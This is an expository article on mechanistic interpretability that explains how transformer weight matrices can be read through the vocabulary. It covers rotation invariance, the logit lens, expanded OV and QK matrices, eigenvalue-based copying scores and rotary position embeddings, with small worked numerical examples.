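# Reading a transformer's weight matrices through its tokens

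## How tokens pass through a transformer, and why its weights need translating

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's large language models. At each position in a text, it computes a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. Training produces the model's weights, which are large matrices of numbers, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computation they carry out. One of its techniques is to multiply a weight matrix by the matrices that connect the model to its vocabulary, which gives a table of scores over words that a person can read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, developed the technique for very small models. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended it to all the weight matrices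 of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### From token to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token can be written as a one-hot vector with 50,257 coordinates, all zero except for a one at the token's place in the list. The embedding matrix W_E turns this vector into a shorter one. In the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.56 billion parameters, the shorter vector has 1,600 coordinates, so W_E has 1,600 rows and 50,257 columns. Multiplying W_E by a one-hot vector picks out one column, the token's embedding.

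The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position of the text. Each of the model's 48 layers computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way for layers to exchange information. They say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds the output of another matrix.

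Every layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the present one. Write x_i for the stream at position i. For each position j up to and including i, a head computes a score

x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j

and a softmax (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their sum) turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

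Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

W_Q, W_K and W_V each map the stream's 1,600 coordinates to 64, and W_O maps 64 back to 1,600. In both formulas the four matrices appear only in pairs. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, determines how strongly the head attends from one position to another, and the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it writes when it attends.

The second part of a layer is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and adds W_out σ(W_in x) to the stream. The nonlinear function σ acts on each hidden coordinate, or neuron, by itself. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, which gives 6,400 neurons in this case. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

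After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream vector into 50,257 scores, one for each vocabulary item. A softmax then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

| Matrix | Rows × columns, largest GPT-2 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 1,600 × 50,257 | gives each vocabulary item its starting vector |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (per head) | 64 × 1,600 | read from the stream |
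| W_O (per head) | 1,600 × 64 | writes to the stream |
| W_QK, W_OV (per head) | 1,600 × 1,600 | the two products, each of rank at most 64 |
| W_in | 6,400 × 1,600 | reads from the stream, one row per neuron |
| W_out | 1,600 × 6,400 | writes to the stream, one column per neuron |
| W_U | 50,257 × 1,600 | turns the final vector into logits |

The shapes assume column vectors, so a matrix is written to the left of the vector it multiplies, and a product of matrices is applied from right to left. Many papers use row vectors, which reverses the order.

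The formulas leave out token positions and normalization. A transformer needs information about where each token stands in the text. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that most recent models instead put this information directly into the vectors that W_Q and W_K produce. The model also rescales the stream before each component uses it, a step called LayerNorm or, in a simpler form, RMSNorm.

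### Why a single weight is unreadable

The entry in row 5 and column 812 of a head's W_V sets how much coordinate 812 of the stream contributes to coordinate 5 of the head's internal vector. Interpreting that entry requires knowing what coordinate 812 represents, but the architecture doesn't assign it a meaning.

The reason is a symmetry. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, in effect a rotation of the 1,600-dimensional space, so that Q^T Q is the identity. Suppose we replace W_E by Q W_E, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (W_O, W_out) by Q on the left, and multiply every matrix that reads from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_U) by Q^T on the right. Each stream vector x then becomes Qx. A head that reads it still computes (W_V Q^T)(Qx) = W_V x, and the head's output is rotated by the same Q as the stream it is added to. At the end, (W_U Q^T)(Qx) = W_U x, so the logits are unchanged.

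A stream with two coordinates shows how rotation changes the weights. Suppose one row of W_V is (3, 0), which appears to detect only the first coordinate. If we rotate both the row and the stream vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees, the row becomes (2.12, 2.12) and the vector becomes (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 3 before and after the rotation, so whether the row appears to pick out one coordinate or mix both depends only on the choice of axes.

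Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved the general statement for transformers with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and so commutes with rotation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which a rotation would disturb, but they showed that a LayerNorm model can first be rewritten as an equivalent RMSNorm model. The same rotation has to be used in the embedding, every layer and the unembedding, because they all share one stream. Engineers now routinely rotate models. *SliceGPT* does it so that some coordinates carry little of the signal and can be deleted, and *DartQuant* (2025) does it before storing the weights at lower precision. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) points out that a rotated copy of a model generally goes undetected, since its outputs are identical to the original's although the numbers in its matrices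 are different.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether the symmetry survives finite-precision arithmetic. They applied the same random rotation to every matrix of a 200-million-parameter model whose normalization is unaffected by rotation. Before rotation, the model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes, was about 3.02. Such rotations raised it very slightly on average, by far less than the difference between two training runs that start from different random numbers.

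The same study found that large values do not spread evenly over the coordinates, as they should if the axes were arbitrary in every respect. In a typical layer of the ordinary model, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. The study ruled out normalization and, less firmly, rounding error as causes. It provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. Its 12-million-parameter model had no such coordinates when trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. So training does affect some axes differently from others, but the model's function still does not depend on the choice of axes, and outliers in a coordinate do not show that it has a meaning.

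Each attention head allows a second rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged. One can rotate the 64 internal coordinates between W_V and W_O, as *DartQuant* also does, and undo the rotation in W_O. Neither matrix is therefore informative on its own, and neither are its 64 individual rows or columns, which is a good reason to work with the product W_OV. An individual neuron, however, is a real unit of the model, because σ acts on each hidden coordinate separately and a rotation there would change the result. Its 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights are still coordinates in the arbitrary axes of the stream.

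Coordinate 812 of a one-hot token vector stands for the same word piece however the residual stream is rotated, and so does coordinate 812 of the logits. This suggests multiplying each weight matrix outward until it begins and ends at tokens. A rotation Q changes the OV matrix to Q W_OV Q^T, but the product W_U W_OV W_E becomes W_U Q^T Q W_OV Q^T Q W_E, in which every Q cancels. This product has 50,257 rows and as many columns, and each entry links one vocabulary item to another. Invariance only makes these entries well defined, and experiments are needed to tell whether they describe what the model does with real text.

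### The model without layers

The simplest product of weight matrices that begins and ends at tokens comes from a transformer with no layers. It embeds the current token and then directly unembeds it, so its logits are the column of W_U W_E for that token. The model has no attention heads to bring in information from earlier positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one.

Training pushes the product W_U W_E toward a table of log-likelihoods for bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. For a current token a, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each next token b equals the frequency with which b follows a in the training text. Since the softmax exponentiates the logits, the entry in row b and column a should be close to the logarithm of that frequency, up to an additive constant for the whole column, which the softmax cancels. The product can only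 approximate the full table, which has about 2.5 billion entries, because the two matrices have only about 160 million between them.

In a transformer with layers, W_U W_E remains as the contribution of the direct path, on which an embedding travels along the residual stream to the unembedding without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues found that in these models it often represents pairs of tokens that no broader grammatical rule covers. Their example is that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

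The example shows why W_U should not reverse W_E, despite the name "unembedding": W_U has to score the token that comes next, not recover the current token that W_E represents. A true inverse would send the vector for "Barack" back to "Barack", so the model without layers would predict that every word repeats itself.

GPT-2 does not fit this account well, because its W_U is the transpose of its W_E. Normalization aside, the product W_E^T W_E is symmetric, so it must give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Each token's score for following itself is on the diagonal and equals the squared length of its embedding. nostalgebraist (2020) noted in *interpreting GPT* that projecting a GPT-2 embedding straight back to the vocabulary gives nearly all the probability to the input token. GPT-2's direct path is therefore closer to copying than to a bigram table, and the layers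 have to account for word order.

Other evidence suggests that the clean result holds only for the model without layers. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) followed several language models through training and found that their predictions first approached word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then moved away from both. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched trained transformers for the parts that reproduce bigram predictions. When only the embedding, unembedding and LayerNorm parameters were kept, the predictions did not correlate highly with bigram statistics; some parameters inside the layers were also needed. In a full model, W_U W_E is one term in a sum, and the other terms produce part of the bigram predictions.

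### Projecting activations and projecting weights

People were multiplying vectors by W_U to see which words score highest before they used the method to read weights. Its best-known form is the logit lens, introduced in nostalgebraist's post, which applies it to activations, the vectors a model computes while processing a particular text. For example, one can run GPT-2 on a passage, take the stream vector x after the twelfth layer, and compute W_U x, skipping the remaining 36 layers. The resulting scores rank the vocabulary at that depth.

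For the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens gave nonsense in some of the earliest layers, then words of the right type, then increasingly good guesses. After "an aut", the guesses in the intermediate layers pointed to "autoreceptor", but the final prediction pointed to "autoregressive". In another test, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the last word. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the ranking only in the very last layers.

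Such readings work only if the intermediate vectors use the same axes as the final one. Applying the same rotation throughout the model is harmless, because it cancels in W_U x. But nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 with a different rotation at each layer, and the lens would return garbage. Residual connections make this less likely, because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, but they do not rule it out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its alternative is to train a small correction for each layer to undo what the *Tuned Lens* documentation describes as rotation, shift or stretching between layers.

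To read weights, one applies the same multiplication to them instead of to activations. Elhage and colleagues argue that the stream is not the fundamental thing to study, since it is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons, and that one can multiply out each contributor's weights to see how it connects to the logits. Dar and colleagues add that analyzing activations requires running the model on many inputs and that the findings may not hold for others, while parameters are the same for every input.

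The plasma sentence shows how the two kinds of reading complement each other. The logit lens shows that the right word comes to the top late in this sentence, but not which head put it there or what happens in any other sentence. From the weights, one could find a head whose OV matrix raises the score of whichever token the head attends to, for "plasma" and for every other item in the vocabulary, including items too rare to appear in a test set. But the weights alone cannot show whether that head attends to "plasma" in this sentence, or whether other components outweigh it. Both depend on the vectors that arrive at the head, which the model produces only when it processes a text.

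Projecting weights also relies on the lens's assumption of shared axes, for both outputs and inputs. It treats W_U as the right decoder for what a middle layer writes, although later layers may transform that output first. It also uses a token's embedding in place of the vector a component receives, which is accurate only at the start of the model. nostalgebraist found that in GPT-2, the stream after the first layer already resembled the final output more than the input. Zhang and colleagues class vocabulary projection as correlational evidence for reasons like these. It takes little compute and helps produce hypotheses, but a high score for a word does not establish that the model needs the component to predict that word. Establishing that requires intervening on the component while the model runs.

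## What a head writes when it attends to a token

In a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, reading weights through the vocabulary is exact, apart from normalization, because every head reads raw embeddings and its output goes directly to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues trained such models and rewrote their whole computation as a short sum of tables over tokens. The models typically had 12 heads with 64 internal coordinates each, a stream of 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

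### From one layer to a sum of paths

Software usually stacks the internal vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. If we cut this matrix into blocks of columns, one per head, the product becomes a sum in which each block W_O multiplies only its own head's vector. Each head therefore adds its own output to the stream, independently of the other heads in the layer.

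In software, a head averages the vectors W_V x_j using the attention weights, then applies W_O. Each weight A_ij is a single number, so W_O can move inside the sum, and the head's output is Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V. This is equivalent to applying the same OV matrix to the vector from each position and then combining the results using the attention weights.

Multiplying W_O and W_V into one matrix helps a reader but would slow down a running model. The product has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, while the two factors together have 98,304. Its rank is still at most 64, since everything the head moves passes through 64 numbers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which gives the same shapes for GPT-2, adds that the effective rank is often far smaller.

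Now let t_j be the one-hot vector of the token at position j, so that the stream starts as x_j = W_E t_j. After the attention layer, the logits at position i are

W_U (W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j),

where h runs over the heads. Multiplying out the bracket gives

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from a token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which can only contribute to bigram predictions. Each head adds one term, so a model with 12 heads has 13 terms. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E in a head's term is that head's expanded OV matrix.

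The derivation leaves out positions and normalization. In these models, position information enters only when a head computes its queries and keys, so it never reaches the OV matrix. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the same expansion to one-layer, one-head models that add a learned position vector to the embedding. Their OV term has a second part, which gives the effect of attending to a position regardless of the token there.

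Normalization before the attention layer depends only on the embedding, so one can apply it to all the columns of W_E in advance. Most of the normalization before the unembedding folds into W_U, but it leaves a scale factor that varies with the text. At any one position, this factor multiplies all 13 terms equally, so it doesn't change their relative sizes.

### Reading the expanded matrix

Each column of the expanded OV matrix contains the amounts the head would add to every logit if it gave all its attention to one particular token. Each row corresponds to a possible next token and shows which attended tokens raise or lower its logit. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) treats every entry as a mapping score from a source token to a target token, so one can score a head on a whole relation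 by looking up its token pairs.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the calculation. Let "cat", "dog" and "the" have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let W_U be the transpose of W_E. The head has a single internal coordinate, with W_V = [1, −1] and W_O = [1, −1]^T. On the input side, W_V W_E = [1, −1, 0], so the head's internal number is 1 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 0 for "the". On the output side, W_U W_O is the column (1, −1, 0), so a positive internal number raises "cat" and lowers "dog". The product of the column and the row is the expanded matrix:

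| Next token | attends to "cat" | attends to "dog" | attends to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "dog" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the text so far is "cat the", and at the second position the head divides its attention equally between the two tokens. It then adds half of the "cat" column and half of the "the" column to the logits, which comes to (0.5, −0.5, 0). The direct path adds the column of W_U W_E for "the", which is (1, 1, 2), so the logits are (1.5, 0.5, 2). The head raises the probability of "cat" from 21% to 33% and lowers that of "dog" from 21% to 12%.

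The example also shows that an entry is multiplied by the attention weight before it takes effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the same product to detect heads that retrieve an answer from earlier text. At each source position, it multiplies the attention weight by the component of the OV output in the answer's direction. If a head wrote the same vector wherever it attended, this score would reduce to one based on attention alone, like those used in earlier detection methods.

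Single entries are hard to interpret for three reasons. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax, so only differences within a column matter. A token with 3 on the diagonal loses probability if every other entry in its column is 5. Entries also grow with the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors, so a large value may reflect a long vector more than anything specific to the head. Finally, Elhage and colleagues point out that a zero doesn't mean the model lacks a relation, since another head may attend to the same token and supply it.

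### Freezing the attention pattern

In an ordinary run, the logits are not a linear function of the tokens. The tokens also determine the attention weights, through a product of two embeddings and a softmax. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice. During the first run one records every attention weight, and during the second one inserts the recorded numbers instead of computing them again. The tokens then enter the formula only as t_i and t_j, each multiplied by fixed matrices and fixed numbers, so the logits are linear in the one-hot vectors. (With normalization, one has to hold its scale factor fixed too.)

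For the text of the first run, the frozen model gives the same logits as the original. Each logit is exactly the sum of a contribution from the direct path and one contribution for each pair of a head and an attended position. In the example, the logit of 1.5 for "cat" is the sum of 1 from the direct path, 0.5 from the head's attention to "cat" and 0 from its attention to "the".

Calculating the logits with frozen attention is exact for the text on which the attention weights were recorded, but it predicts the effect of an edit only if the attention stays the same. If "dog" replaces "cat" and the attention stays frozen, the logits become (0.5, 1.5, 2). In a real run, "dog" could also draw more or less attention than "cat" did, and the frozen calculation leaves that out.

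If two positions give the same weight to the same earlier token, the head writes the same contribution from that token to both, whatever tokens are at those positions. The current token can influence a head's output only by changing where the head attends. This restriction shapes the skip-trigrams that one-layer models learn, which are patterns where an earlier token changes the prediction after the current one.

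### Copying and its eigenvalues

A head copies if its attention to a token makes the model more likely to predict that token next. This is useful because texts repeat themselves. A name that has occurred once, for example, will probably occur again. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models use a very large share of their capacity for copying. When these heads attend to a token, they raise that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Elhage and colleagues regard copying as a primitive form of in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to adapt its predictions to the text it is processing.

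Each head's matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to establish this by reading them all. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarized each head with one number, a statistic based on eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. In the example, v = (1, −1, 0) stands for "cat" minus "dog". Multiplying it by the expanded matrix gives (2, −2, 0), which is 2v, so the eigenvalue is 2.

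In a real model, an eigenvector mixes many tokens, usually with both signs. If its eigenvalue is positive, the eigenvector describes roughly two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words, and attending to a token in one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other. A negative eigenvalue means the combination suppresses itself. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the matrix rotates one combination of tokens into another.

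To summarize the eigenvalues, one divides their sum by the sum of their absolute values:

Σ λ_k / Σ |λ_k|.

The ratio is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. It is always real, because complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel. It also does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, so halving every weight in W_O would halve what the head writes without changing the ratio.

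By this measure, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which matched what they saw when they inspected the expanded matrices. This result is informative only if heads wouldn't score highly by chance. The closest well-studied random case is the Ginibre matrix, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. Its eigenvalues, many of them complex, lie symmetrically around zero, so the ratio for a 64-by-64 matrix is typically within a few hundredths of zero. The theory doesn't strictly apply to the OV matrix, which is a product of several matrices, but Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their untrained heads appeared to follow the same distribution. The excess of positive eigenvalues must therefore come from training.

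The same pattern appears in much smaller models, where the matrix can be checked entry by entry. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models with a vocabulary of six names and two special markers. Each sequence contained two names, one of them twice, and the model had to predict the name that occurred once. In a model with a single head, attending to a name strongly raised that name's logit and slightly lowered those of the other names, which is close to ideal copying. The model still failed at the task because its head attended about equally to both names and copied both, so the model gave each a probability of about one half.

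A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. The first head had the eigenvalues of a copying head, and its output pointed mostly toward the sum of the two names. Half of the second head's eigenvalues were positive, and the rest were complex with negative real parts. Its output pointed mostly toward the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name largely cancelled when the two outputs were added. Adhikari warns that this division is not clean, because the second head also wrote some of the sum. The task also has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

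Elhage and colleagues also considered tests for copying that don't use eigenvalues. One is to look at the diagonal directly, and in their models its entries were mostly very positive. Another is to pick tokens at random and count how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. A looser version counts how often the token is among the few whose probability it raises most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space. These tests all indicated that the heads were copying, but Elhage and colleagues didn't think any of them was a fully robust definition of copying.

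The tests are related through the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. In the three-token example, the diagonal entries 1, 1 and 0 add up to 2, the only non-zero eigenvalue. The numerator of the eigenvalue ratio is therefore the total effect of all tokens on their own logits, so a positive ratio means that tokens raise their own logits on average. Individual tokens can still be exceptions, as in the example, where the head has the highest possible score but never copies "the".

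It isn't always clear what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Such a head carries over a property of the attended word without necessarily making the word itself more likely. Another problem is that most heads in pretrained models with many layers don't read raw embeddings.

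The test uses the expanded matrix because W_OV alone can give the wrong answer. An exercise in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that copies coordinates 0 to 3 of a 16-coordinate stream into coordinates 8 to 11. Its OV matrix has four ones and zeros everywhere else. Applying the matrix twice gives zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero, even though the head copies the four numbers exactly. Whether the head raises the attended token's logit depends on how W_U maps coordinates 8 to 11 to logits, and only the expanded matrix includes that information.

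### Why the eigenvalues are cheap to compute

At the usual four bytes per entry, a single expanded matrix takes about 10 gigabytes. The computation required by standard eigenvalue methods grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's width, so applying them to all 12 heads would be very slow. But there is no need to build the matrix, because everything the head writes passes through its 64 internal coordinates.

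Write the expanded matrix as a product AB, where A = W_U W_O has 50,000 rows and 64 columns, and B = W_V W_E has 64 rows and 50,000 columns. The reverse product BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O has only 64 rows and 64 columns, and its non-zero eigenvalues are the same. The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer lens.FactoredMatrix*, part of a standard software library for this kind of work, gives the proof in one line. If BAv = λv, then

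AB(Av) = A(BAv) = λ(Av),

so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue. (Av can't be zero if λ isn't, since BAv would then be zero too.) The argument also works in the other direction, so neither product has a non-zero eigenvalue that the other lacks. The remaining eigenvalues of the large matrix, nearly 50,000 of them, are all zero and add nothing to the ratio.

In the three-token example, B is the row [1, −1, 0] and A is the column (1, −1, 0). The product AB is the three-by-three table above, and BA is the single number 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 2, which is the eigenvalue found before.

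For a real head, the smaller matrix is about 780 times narrower, which reduces the work of finding eigenvalues by a factor of nearly half a billion. Forming it takes about five billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping all such matrices as two factors, split at the narrowest point. This also makes single columns easy to read. Multiplying the embedding of "cat" by W_V, W_O and W_U in turn gives what the head writes for "cat", without computing the other columns.

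Reversing the order is safe for eigenvalues and the trace, but it generally changes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. If A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row [0, 1], then AB contains a single one and has norm 1, but BA is zero. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly reversed the order when computing this norm in their software to measure how strongly some heads read the output of others. They later corrected the one diagram affected, and the corrected version showed more interaction between heads.

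### Positive eigenvalues without copying

A head's expanded matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even if the head lowers the logit of a token it attends to. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the expanded matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4). Its trace is 3 and its determinant is 2, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and the head has a perfect copying score of 1. But the first column is (−1, 3), so when the head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

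This happens because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1 and (2, −3) with eigenvalue 2, point in nearly the same direction. The first token, (1, 0), is a difference between two larger vectors, 3 × (1, −1) − (2, −3). The matrix leaves the first vector unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (3, −3) − (4, −6) = (−1, 3). The token's own coordinate has changed from 1 to −1, even though the matrix preserves the direction of both eigenvectors.

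This can't happen in a symmetric matrix. We can always choose its eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so if all its eigenvalues are positive, its diagonal entries are positive too. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) wrongly concludes that an OV matrix with real, positive eigenvalues must be symmetric; the two-token matrix is a counterexample.

Even a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues doesn't guarantee copying, in the sense of making the attended token a more likely prediction. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) is symmetric and has eigenvalues of about 0.17 and 5.83. Attending to the first token raises that token's logit by 1 and the second token's by 2, so the first token becomes less likely relative to the second.

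Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". They treat the score as strong evidence because high values are unlikely by default and matched what they saw in the matrices. That seems reasonable for separating likely copying heads from the rest, but a claim about a particular token requires checking that token's column.

The blog post *An induction head in disguise* trains a six-layer, character-level transformer on Nietzsche's writings and computes the score for all 24 heads. One head scores 0.615, and the next highest scores 0.35. The post then examines the top head's diagonal, after dividing out the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors. When the head attends to a character, it raises that character's own logit in many cases, including the quotation mark and the opening bracket, but it lowers the logit of the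 closing bracket.

Off the diagonal, attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing one, as a rule for completing brackets would require. But on a few hand-written test sentences, the head attended to the most recent bracket whether or not it still needed closing. The readings from the weights are approximate because the head sits deep in the model and the calculation uses raw embeddings.

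## Which tokens a head attends to, and the patterns this produces

The expanded OV matrix gives the effect of attending to a token, but not when a head attends to it. That information is in the QK matrix, and multiplying this matrix out to the vocabulary gives a second table of token pairs.

### A score for every pair of tokens

In a one-layer model, the stream at position i is still the raw embedding W_E t_i when the head reads it. Substituting this into the formula for the attention score gives

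x_i^T W_QK x_j = t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j.

The matrix in brackets is the expanded QK matrix, with one row and one column for every vocabulary item. The entry in row a and column b is the score when the present token is a and the token at the other position is b. Elhage and colleagues call a the destination and b the source, because the head moves information from b to a. (Real models also divide each score by the square root of the head's internal width, which is 8 for a width of 64. The examples below leave this out.)

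Like the expanded OV matrix, the expanded QK matrix is a product of two thin factors, (W_Q W_E)^T and W_K W_E, so it need not be built in full. It is generally not symmetric because W_Q and W_K are separate matrices, so "the" can attend strongly to "cat" even if "cat" hardly attends to "the".

The three-token vocabulary from the previous section needs only two more weights matrices to become a complete model. Let W_Q = [1, 1] and W_K = [1, 0]. Then W_Q W_E = [1, 1, 2] contains the queries of "cat", "dog" and "the", W_K W_E = [1, 0, 1] contains their keys, and the products are the scores:

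| Destination | source "cat" | source "dog" | source "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "the" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the text "cat the", the second position gives both tokens a score of 2, so it divides its attention equally, as the earlier example assumed. If "dog" replaces "cat", the scores are 0 and 2, and the softmax gives "dog" a weight of 12%. The head then adds 0.12 times the "dog" column of the OV table, so the logits are about (0.88, 1.12, 2). The calculation with frozen attention gave (0.5, 1.5, 2), which overstates the effect of the edit because "dog" gets much less attention than "cat" did.

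### Why scores compare only within a row

As with logits, adding a constant to every score for one destination doesn't change the softmax output, so a row of (102, 100, 102) produces the same attention as (2, 0, 2). Entries in the same column therefore aren't comparable. For example, the score for attending to "cat" is 2 from "the" and 1 from "dog", but this alone doesn't show that "the" attends more to "cat" than "dog" does.

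The difference between two scores in a row determines the ratio of attention the two sources receive. If one source scores 2 more than another, it receives e^2, or about 7.4, times as much attention. Adding a positive constant to a whole column increases the attention that source receives from every destination.

One could try to make rows comparable by subtracting each row's average, but Elhage and colleagues say there is no clear right way to do this. A plain average over the vocabulary gives a rare word piece the same weight as a comma, and an average weighted by frequency depends on the kind of text. Any such correction would also leave out the effect of the other tokens in the text. If a source token scores 2 more than each of the other tokens, it receives 45% of the attention when there are nine others and 0.7% when there are 999.

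### Position, rotation and other changes to the score

The expanded QK matrix compares only tokens, so it misses a head that attends to the previous position whatever the token there. Elhage and colleagues found a small number of mainly positional heads in their one-layer models, including one that attends to either the present or the previous token. Their models add a position vector p_i to the stream just before W_Q and W_K, which turns the score into

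(W_E t_i + p_i)^T W_QK (W_E t_j + p_j).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is the token-to-token score from the table. Another, p_i^T W_QK p_j, depends only on the two positions. The other two each combine a token with a position.

The position term can be largest at a particular distance because the position vectors are made of sines and cosines. For one pair of coordinates, p_i = (cos ωi, sin ωi), if W_QK rotates the pair by the angle ω, the term equals cos(ω(i − j − 1)), which is largest when j is the position just before i. Pairs with other frequencies can peak at the same distance, and the sum over pairs then has a sharp peak at the previous position.

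Many recent models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common choice both for standard attention and for the grouped variant explained below. RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, which becomes

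x_i^T W_Q^T R_Δ W_K x_j, with Δ = i − j.

The expanded matrix W_E^T W_Q^T R_Δ W_K W_E is thus a different table at each distance Δ. How much the tables differ depends on which coordinate pairs the head uses, since some rotate much faster than others. With 64 coordinates and the usual base constant of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position. If a query and a key are both (1, 0) in that pair, they contribute 1 to the score at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.99 at distance three. If they are both (1, 0) in the slowest pair, they still contribute 0.99 at a distance of a thousand positions.

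In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) separates the QK matrix into a static part, W_Q^T W_K, and a positional part, W_Q^T (R_Δ − I) W_K. He measures a head's capacity to use position by dividing the squared size of the positional part by that of the static part, then averaging this ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the model's context length. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ratio was low for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rank correlation between the ratio and a behavioral score for induction ranged from −0.55 to −0.74.

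For heads with a low ratio, the table at distance zero should approximate the tables at other distances fairly well. The ratio describes only what the weights make possible, so position may still have no effect on a high-ratio head's attention in a particular text. Bento also notes that the ratio is subject to the problem of constants, because adding one to all of a destination's scores can change the ratio but leaves the attention unchanged.

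RoPE also gives some of a head's internal coordinates a fixed role. Without it, one can apply any invertible matrix to the keys and undo it in the queries. With RoPE, as Bento points out, the only such changes still possible are rotations and rescalings within each pair of coordinates. One can therefore separate the part of a score that comes from the fast pairs from the part that comes from the slow ones. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) further divides the score in models that rotate only some of the coordinates. The unrotated coordinates contribute the same score at every distance, so a single table gives their contribution exactly.

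OV readings do not need this correction, because the OV matrix remains one fixed matrix under ordinary RoPE. *RoVE* (2026) notes this and proposes making the value path depend on position as well.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one W_K and one W_V but keep their own W_Q and W_O. Each head still has its own QK matrix, which expands by the same formula. But if 32 heads share 8 key matrices, the four heads in each group compute identical keys for every token. Any difference between their attention patterns must come from their queries, so their tables are less independent than those of four ordinary heads.

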